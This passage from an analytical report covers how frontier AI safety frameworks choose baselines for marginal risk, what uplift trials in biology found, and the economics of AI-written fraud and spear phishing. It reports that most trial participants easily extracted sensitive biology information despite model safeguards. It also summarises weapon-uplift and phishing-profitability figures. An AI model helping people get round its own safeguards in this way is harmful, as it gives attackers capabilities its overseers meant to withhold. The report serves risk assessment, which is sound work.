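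Other thresholds in the same document make different comparisons, or none. A model reaches the High threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The High threshold for cyberattacks refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and makes no comparison.

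At a later stage, when OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. So the comparison with a fixed year helps determine whether a model needs safeguards, and the models now available can affect how strong those safeguards have to be.

OpenAI kept the comparison with 2021 in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The comparison now defines the middle of three tiers of risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons. The lowest tier includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", again without a year. A model could fit both tiers if it adds little to today's search engines, which often display an AI-written answer above the links,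 but a lot to those of 2021. In that case, the higher tier should presumably apply.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the original framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention the 2021 baseline. The company was still using the original framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

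Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses both a human expert and a fixed year for comparison. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A model meets it if the team could use the model to do work that "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, a small number might be hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3, according to the version history on the policy's web page.

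Because the threshold refers to recruiting a specialist, it accounts for scarcity as well as skill. Without the footnote about 2023, "otherwise" could be read as today's world. A second model that could replace the specialist would then not meet the threshold, because the team could already use the first one.

Anthropic's other thresholds also vary in their baselines. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no stated comparison world. For AI research, one test is whether progress has doubled compared with the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, which is a baseline without AI for that one activity.

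OpenAI's and Anthropic's baseline years are only two years apart, but OpenAI released GPT-4 between them, in March 2023. Any help GPT-4 could give therefore counts as new under OpenAI's standard but not under Anthropic's. This may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices and known threats, while Anthropic's concerns well-funded teams and new weapons, and GPT-4 probably did little to replace a world-leading specialist.

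Three other companies described the comparison more briefly in their 2025 frameworks. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If that test is taken literally, neither of two equally capable models could meet it. Microsoft included the open-weight models available at the time of the assessment. This baseline changes as new open-weight models are released, but it leaves out closed models, which makes some sense because their owners can still restrict them. Amazon gave internet search as an example of an existing tool but didn't specify a year for the comparison.

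OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own rules for deciding which dangers to track. One rule is that a danger must be "net new", which OpenAI defines more carefully than Meta's phrase suggests. An outcome is new if the same actor could not have produced it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The Icelandic frauds would count as new, because people could always write such letters but not for a few cents each. They would still fail OpenAI's separate test of severity.

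### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort the comparison worlds into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, though it may still include GPT-4. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The important difference is that only the post-AI baseline changes as new models are released. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and concluded that companies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they are using.

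They are mainly concerned about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each new model could then look only slightly riskier than the ones before it, while the total risk grew to an unacceptable level. The ten Icelandic models described earlier, which each added one fraud a year, are a mild example. The total grows faster if each model is riskier than the last by a fixed percentage.

Suppose there are 20 frauds a year, and each of ten models in turn raises the number by 10%. After the tenth, the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was.

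| Model | Frauds a year after its release | Added to the model before | Increase since the last model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.0 | 2.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 32.2 | 2.9 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 51.9 | 4.7 | 10% | 159% |

Every developer can honestly report an increase of 10%, but the tenth model adds more than twice as many frauds as the first because it adds 10% of a larger number. If the ten models come from ten different companies, no company has added more than five frauds a year, and none has a particular reason to work out the total.

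*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase in absolute terms instead of as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. This would help a little here. If a rule allowed each model to add two frauds a year instead of 10%, there would be 40 frauds a year after ten models instead of 52, but that is still double the starting number. A rule that capped the total increase since the start at 50% would have stopped the series at the fifth model.

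*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects especially to a company justifying an open-weight release by comparing the new model with its own previous open-weight release. Nobody can withdraw the earlier model, so the company would be justifying new risk by pointing to risk it had already created.

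A moving baseline does not have to let risk accumulate. The French rule for trams prevents this by requiring each new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. In the AI example, risk accumulates because each developer is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, and the next developer's added risk is then measured from that higher level.

The arithmetic also assumes that nobody responds. If banks improved their checks after each release and prevented a tenth of the remaining frauds, each round would multiply the total by 1.1 and then by 0.9. After ten models there would be about 18 frauds a year, slightly fewer than at the start. Whether risk accumulates depends on how quickly defenders adapt, which may be faster for fraudulent letters than for biological weapons. A post-AI baseline makes it easy to overlook a failure to adapt, because each new baseline already includes the losses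 from earlier rounds.

### The case against a fixed year

A fixed year avoids this problem but has several disadvantages of its own, which grow as the year recedes.

One problem with comparing against the tools of a fixed year is that attackers now have newer ones. A fraudster in 2026 who cannot get the newest model will use another current model rather than the translation software of 2021. As ordinary models improve, most of them may exceed a threshold set against the older tools, and it will then no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention. Supporters of a fixed year can reply that if nearly every model has become dangerous, nearly every model needs safeguards. That is a fair reply when all the models have owners who can add safeguards. It is weaker when free open-weight models already give the same help, because safeguards on one more model would then inconvenience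 its legitimate users and stop few attackers.

The pre-AI world also becomes hard to recreate in an experiment. To give a control group the tools of 2021, an experimenter has to find participants who have not already learned the subject from a chatbot and give them a search engine without AI-written answers. Even then, many of the web pages they find will contain newer text written by AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that studies of uplift in weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model, explicitly or implicitly, with internet search. Internet search was a pre-AI baseline in 2021, but it is gradually becoming a post-AI one because search engines have changed, even if the study design stays the same.

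The baseline can instead be estimated from historical records. Murray and colleagues use incident reports, case studies and the past frequency of events, then have experts in the field review each scenario. This should work best for common crimes such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Few biological attacks have occurred, so a baseline for them has to rely much more on judgement.

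The choice of year is also somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI, for example, uses 2021 for weapons and 2024 for AI research. A company could make its models look less risky by choosing a later year, or by moving the year forward whenever it revised its policy. A year that moved forward every two years would be a post-AI baseline that updates slowly, and it would allow the same accumulation.

The most serious objection to comparing a model with the tools of 2021 is that this can mislead decisions about release. If a rival already sells an equally fluent Icelandic model, the comparison overstates what a developer would achieve by withholding its own. Despite its warning about exponential growth, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an assessment of the marginal risk of releasing a particular model could usefully compare it with other available models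 instead of the web.

### Two figures for two questions

The two kinds of baseline conflict only if one figure has to serve every purpose. In the series where each model increased fraud by 10%, there are about 52 frauds a year after the tenth model, compared with 20 at the start, so the ten models together have added 32. If the tenth developer had withheld its model and no similar one had appeared, there would be about 47, so the decision to release it added about five frauds a year.

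A government deciding whether banks need stronger checks, or whether to regulate all ten developers, should look at the figure of 32. If it saw only ten separate reports of a 10% increase, it might not notice that fraud had more than doubled. The tenth developer's board should look at the figure of five when deciding whether to release its model. If it saw only the figure of 32, it might withhold the model and expect this to prevent far more fraud than it would.

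Neither figure can substitute for the other. Withholding one model could prevent no frauds whether the total increase is ten or ten thousand. The two figures are equal when only one developer has the skill, because withholding that developer's model would prevent the whole increase, and they differ more as others acquire the skill.

A developer that has both estimates can easily report them, but it has to make clear which is which. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This last recommendation is much harder to follow, because each developer controls only its own models.

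Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. Its regular risk reports must also analyse the total risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. They give no increase since 2023, so readers who want to know how much the risk has changed still need to find a figure for that year.

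The policy uses "marginal risk analysis" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean arguing that Anthropic's own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company relies partly on this argument to go ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, as well as by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

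## What controlled trials have found in biology

The figures for fraud with and without the Icelandic model are invented, because nobody can observe the same year both ways. An uplift trial approximates that comparison by observing two groups of people. One group attempts a task with the tools of the comparison world, and the other has the same tools plus an AI model. If people are assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the model. Such trials are especially useful for biological weapons, because there have been too few attacks to estimate a baseline from past cases.

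The control group works without the model, and the rules for that group define the baseline. Anthropic gave its control groups the internet to compare its model with the "most easily accessible alternative". Other experimenters have mostly done the same, but they have to decide which parts of the internet to allow. By 2025, the internet included chatbots, search engines that display AI-written answers, and forums where strangers answer questions.

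*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. The control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums such as Reddit but not post questions there, and they could not use email or messaging apps. The experimenters blocked AI models, including the AI answers in search engines, on the participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the group admitted using AI occasionally anyway, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

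These rules create a pre-AI baseline, but it differs somewhat from the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework. Participants had the web pages and videos available in 2025, and all of them had taken a four-hour course on using language models before the experimenters divided them into groups. The baseline also represents a person working without anyone to ask for help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two earlier trials, both from 2024, that tested written work. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat and found that GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly compared with the internet, and the gain was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND compared plans for biological attacks that people made with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable they were.

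Few developers ran such trials at first. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running one. It evidently did not count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The few trials that involved real laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

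### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no experience of biology lab work. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

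Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and taught them only about safety. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

There were five tasks. Three of them formed the "core" sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants made a type of virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

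| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Active Site chose in advance. Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. With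 several tasks and two ways of counting participants, such a result could arise by chance, but most of the other differences were in the same direction.

Pass rates don't show partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 steps, all but the last step of assembling DNA. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but did not help more people finish everything within eight weeks.

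Both groups rated YouTube, which was already part of the baseline, as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey laboratory skills better than text, which bears on a wider dispute about know-how that people gain only by practice.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The way people used the models may have been part of the problem. Two-fifths of the model group never showed a model a picture, although a picture might have helped it identify what was going wrong. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but that comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

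### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no good reason to reject the idea that the models made no difference to completing the core tasks, but it does not show that they made none. A trial with two people in each group, for example, would almost never find a significant difference, however good the model was.

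People with AI models completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without them. If two more people in the model group had completed the tasks, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

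Active Site had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The odds of success in the control group were 5 to 71. If models had doubled those odds, about 12% of the model group would have succeeded, but a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would require roughly 450 people in each group.

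Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed about 1.4 times as often at a typical task of this kind as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the true ratio was above 1 at about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

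The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the estimate was 1.32. Four successes and five successes provide very little information, so the estimate depends mostly on the separate tasks, where the model group usually did better. Hong and colleagues chose this method after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a test chosen in advance, but it uses more of the trial's results.

If 1,000 similar novices tried the core tasks under the same conditions, about 66 would finish with the internet alone. With models, the best estimate is that 87 would finish, with an interval from about 45 to 155. Assuming zero uplift because the difference was "not significant" would therefore put an assessor below the best estimate, and assuming five-fold uplift because models do well in biology exams would put them well outside the interval.

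The trial was more conclusive about how hard the work is. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting, to predict the results. The median prediction was that 12% would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rates, since 27% would have meant about 21 finishers in the model group instead of four. They were only probably wrong about how many times more often people would succeed with models, because the ratio between the two predictions, 2.25, is just inside the interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

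The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. People who do a job every day may forget how hard it is for beginners, and experts who overestimate what beginners can do without a model will misjudge what the model adds. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, considers measuring novices' ability one of its main benefits. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Righetti explains that experts had disagreed widely about that ability, and that a later finding of, say, 15 percentage points of uplift would now be easier to interpret.

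A trial like this measures only one part of marginal risk, which is how much a model changes one kind of person's chance of succeeding at an assigned task. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. They also gave estimates for a hypothetical new trial. Their median was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with models, so a five-fold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled the risk they expected. Presumably they expected much of the danger to come from accidents, governments and experts, which help for novices would not affect.

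### Much larger gains on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities. They tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

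One group of ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but the results for most of the tests depend on these ten people. A second group of 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, each either with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

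The control rules resembled Active Site's but relied more on trust. Participants switched off AI answers in their search engine, and the researchers could see model use on the study's own platform but not elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for good answers. A few people found questions from two of the public tests online, and the researchers ended data collection for one of those tests early.

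Zhang and colleagues also had experts' scores for four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the extra time may explain part of their advantage. Comparisons with human performance often have such problems. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of these comparisons in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in their design and reporting. The figure of 4.16 avoids this problem because it compares novices with novices.

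The models alone often did better than novices using them. In those cases, the measured uplift was less than the models could have provided. Some novices must have ignored or changed correct answers, or asked poor questions. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

The four-fold gain and the lack of a significant gain are compatible because the two trials measured different things, even though they used many of the same models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues marked answers, which a model can produce by itself. Active Site judged what people had made with their own hands, and they needed more than a correct answer to make it.

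The two ratios also have different maximum values, because each maximum depends on the control group's success rate. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. A four-fold gain is possible only when the control group's success rate is a quarter or less. Comparing the two ratios without the underlying success rates is therefore misleading.

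Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute fit the same pattern. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on one test that again measured a written product. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone.

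The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model. Their success alone does not show uplift, so this finding is not necessarily more alarming than Active Site's. Most of Active Site's control group grew cells without a model, which surprised the researchers, who had expected beginners to find that task difficult.

### Where the model users went wrong

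Assembling DNA was the only task at which the model group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right components from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. This step needed no laboratory skill, and a good model should have been able to help with it.

In the original analysis, participants seemed to have little trouble choosing materials. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those appeared to request the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task. This suggested that most failures happened during the lab work, which the models could not do for them.

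In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had ordered several components, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination and four the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the earlier count implied.

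The models had often given incorrect advice in the conversations. Models from 2026 no longer make the consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, and they handle badly written questions better. So at least some of the failures in 2025 came from model faults that developers have since corrected, rather than from a lack of practical skill that no model could supply.

A group with newer models might do better. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. If success at this one task doubled and nothing else changed,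 the share completing all three core tasks might rise from about 5% to 10%. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results, but not the reanalysis, gave a median prediction of 7% for a repeat in 2026.

The counts of 60, 29 and 12 cover only the group with models, so they explain why model users failed but do not measure how much the models added. Measuring that would require the same recount for the internet-only group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original way of counting. If many people in the internet-only group also ordered the right components and then used the wrong ones, that group's success rate at the bench was also higher than it seemed. The original comparison of 16% with 18% is unaffected, because it depends only on who finished.

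The reanalysis limits how long the trial's results remain useful. The upper bound of about 2.6 on uplift for a typical task applies to mid-2025 models and to people with little practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Trials with 2026 models

Large trials are too slow to keep up with new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. This would work only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards, which rules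 out open-weight models. Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve.

Anthropic has published smaller trials of its 2026 models, in which people wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic uplift trial, in 2025, contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

The most informative of the newer trials is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times alone.

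This design has both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than people with only the internet. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, so the new model also improved on what was already available. Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0, which again suggests that the human users added little. The best plan had two critical errors. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical errors notable.

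These groups were small enough to produce odd results. In an earlier trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days to use their 16 hours, instead of three, which could explain the difference, but so could chance. Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the effect, because with only six people in a control group, a difference has to be large to reach significance.

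In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The company found significant uplift, but with only three people in the control group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the group's average considerably.

Five teams of three tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, and all had Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, although every plan had critical gaps. Active Site's trial gives a reason to be careful with such reports. Participants who did not use the models during that trial became more confident that the models would help, while those who used them became less confident. For a related exercise on protecting crops, graders estimated how long the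 work would have taken without AI, so the baseline was an informed guess rather than a measurement.

By September Anthropic relied mainly on experts' ratings. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to score the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Raters have to imagine the baseline. The biologists' median score was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. That spread may reflect differences in their questions, their skill in using the model or their ideas of what a web search can find.

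Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards for one model, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about the size of the uplift, which they would need to estimate the total risk. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR have encouraged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

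### Whom the control groups leave out

People in these control groups have a good internet connection but no AI and nobody to talk to. Few real attackers fit that description, so the measured uplift can be too high or too low.

Some attackers could ask an expert for help. Active Site blocked email and messages to prevent this in its trial, which was necessary for a clean comparison between a model and the internet. A model would probably provide less uplift to someone with a cooperative microbiologist friend, but it might still provide some. According to Transformer's account of the British tests, models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates when people needed to find out why an experiment had failed. A trial could compare models with experts directly by giving a third group access to a human adviser.

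Almost anyone can now use an older or open-weight AI model, so a developer deciding whether to release a new one needs a control group with access to existing models. The Mythos Preview trial had such a group, but it used another of the developer's own models rather than the best open-weight model an attacker could download. Comparing two good models takes more participants, because the difference between them is usually smaller than that between a model and none. METR notes that adding another model to a trial is easy once participants have been recruited, but splitting them into more groups makes each group smaller.

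Attackers may also work in teams and divide the work by skill. A team that includes a biologist needs less biological help from a model, but the biologist can also recognise the model's mistakes. In September, Anthropic's expert testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Uplift could therefore be larger or smaller for a skilled team than for a novice, and testing only novices cannot show which. Righetti expects trials of expert teams working on new designs to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define for work nobody has done before.

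Determination is probably the hardest quality to reproduce in a trial. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, forbade them to study at home, and gave them 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks. It also supplied the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. A determined person could continue for years and learn to use the models well, which might increase the uplift. But with enough time, some people without models would also succeed. A model would only save them time, as it might have done for the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

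## Substitutes: how much harm would have happened by other means

A tool that only saves time can still add harm if its user spends that time on more attempts. How much harm it adds depends partly on its substitutes, which are other sources or skills that can do the same job. A translator, for example, is a substitute for the Icelandic model.

Displacement is the share of AI-assisted harm that would have happened by other means without the AI. The police find AI-written letters in 30 frauds, of which 20 would have happened anyway, so displacement is two thirds. The remaining third is what the model adds:

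added harm = AI-assisted harm × (1 − displacement)

Displacement averages two thirds, but it is complete among the fraudsters who write good Icelandic and only one third among those who do not.

A perfect substitute does the job as well as the model, while a partial one does it less well or does only part of it. Even when a substitute works equally well, the model can add harm by being cheaper. Suppose a skilled translator's letters are as convincing as the model's, but the translator charges 100 euros and the model costs a few cents. If the low price attracts 500 new fraudsters in addition to the existing 1,000, and the success rate stays at 2%, there will be 30 frauds instead of 20.

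If the model also raises the success rate to 3%, there will be 45 frauds, so the model adds 25 and displacement falls to 44%. Of those 25, ten come from the original fraudsters' better letters, ten come from the newcomers at the old success rate, and five come from the newcomers' better letters.

### Price, scale and speed

A new tool can increase harm in several ways. The table below uses invented figures to show each one separately. Each row starts with 1,000 fraudsters who each make one attempt a year and together commit 20 frauds, then changes one thing.

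| Change | Example | Frauds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality | 3% of attempts succeed instead of 2% | 30 |
| New entrants | 1,500 people try instead of 1,000 | 30 |
| Larger scale | Each person makes two attempts a year | 40 |
| Higher speed | Police used to stop a fifth of attempts during the two-day wait for a translator, and now have no time to | 25 |
| Lower price alone | Nobody changes what they do | 20 |

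The last row shows that a lower price makes fraudsters richer but adds harm only if it leads more people to attempt fraud or the same people to attempt it more often.

The effects of these changes multiply. If the first four all happened, there would be about 112 frauds, whereas adding up the separate increases gives 65. In practice, the fraudsters would probably run out of something else before reaching 112, such as bank accounts to receive the money.

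### Fake intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk, even though people had long made fake intimate images with Photoshop. Photoshop is only a partial substitute because it takes skill. A Telegram bot that people were already using by 2020 was a closer substitute because it required no skill. Comparing the newer models only with Photoshop would make them look more novel than they were.

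However, somebody had to run the bot, so a platform could shut it down. Nobody can shut down photo-editing software on a home computer or see what people make with it. An open model is as easy to use as the bot and as private as the photo editor, a combination neither older tool offered.

The main change is probably that people without editing skills now make the images. The documented cases do not show how many of the makers would otherwise have used Photoshop or a bot.

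Someone who once spent an evening on one picture can now make a hundred, so counting images would not show how much harm would have happened without AI. The number of victims is a better measure of volume, because a hundred pictures of one person and one picture each of a hundred people are different harms. To estimate how much AI replaced other methods, researchers would also need to know what the makers had used before, or would have used instead.

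### Phishing against human writers

For phishing there are direct comparisons with human writers. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent harmless imitations to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, who were expecting marketing emails. They then estimated what a real phisher would earn per hour, after subtracting the average Russian wage of $5.47 that the person could have earned in an ordinary job:

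| Type of email | Recipients who clicked | Assumed human time per email | Estimated gain per hour over an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | about 4 minutes | $36.50 |

The AI's emails were good enough to substitute for the experts'. Someone who could write only ordinary phishing emails would have improved from 12% to 54% by using the AI. But with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts.

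A tool can attract new people to phishing by raising what they can earn, even if it is no better than an expert. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud worth $136. An expert writing by hand reaches two people an hour and can expect to earn about $3.40, less than the Russian wage, while someone using AI reaches 60 people an hour and can expect about $100. Having a person check each AI-written email raised the click rate slightly but cut earnings by more than half, so a profit-seeking phisher would accept slightly worse emails to send more of them.

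Developing the tool would cost about $16,000 in labour. To recover that, a phisher would need roughly 10,000 targets, or about 54,000 at the lowest assumed conversion rate of 0.6% of clicks. The conversion rates come from legitimate marketing because Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for fraud.

These estimates probably exaggerate how much AI adds. The experts wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to all 25 people in their group, rather than writing to each separately. If it took them 30 minutes, they spent little more than a minute per recipient, about the same as the AI user. AI's advantage should be larger when recipients have less in common. The model also implies that ordinary phishing is never profitable, yet the FBI received about 300,000 phishing reports in 2023. Phishers send the same message to thousands of people instead of spending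 15 minutes on each.

The AI emails cost about $0.04 each in 2024, including automated research on the recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email at $0.002 to $0.004 when the attacker already has the recipient's data. At $0.04 each, 10,000 emails cost $400, and at $0.003 they cost $30. Few criminals deterred by a cost of $400 are likely to go ahead at $30, so most of the effect of cheaper writing may already have happened.

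### Replacing the workers in a romance scam

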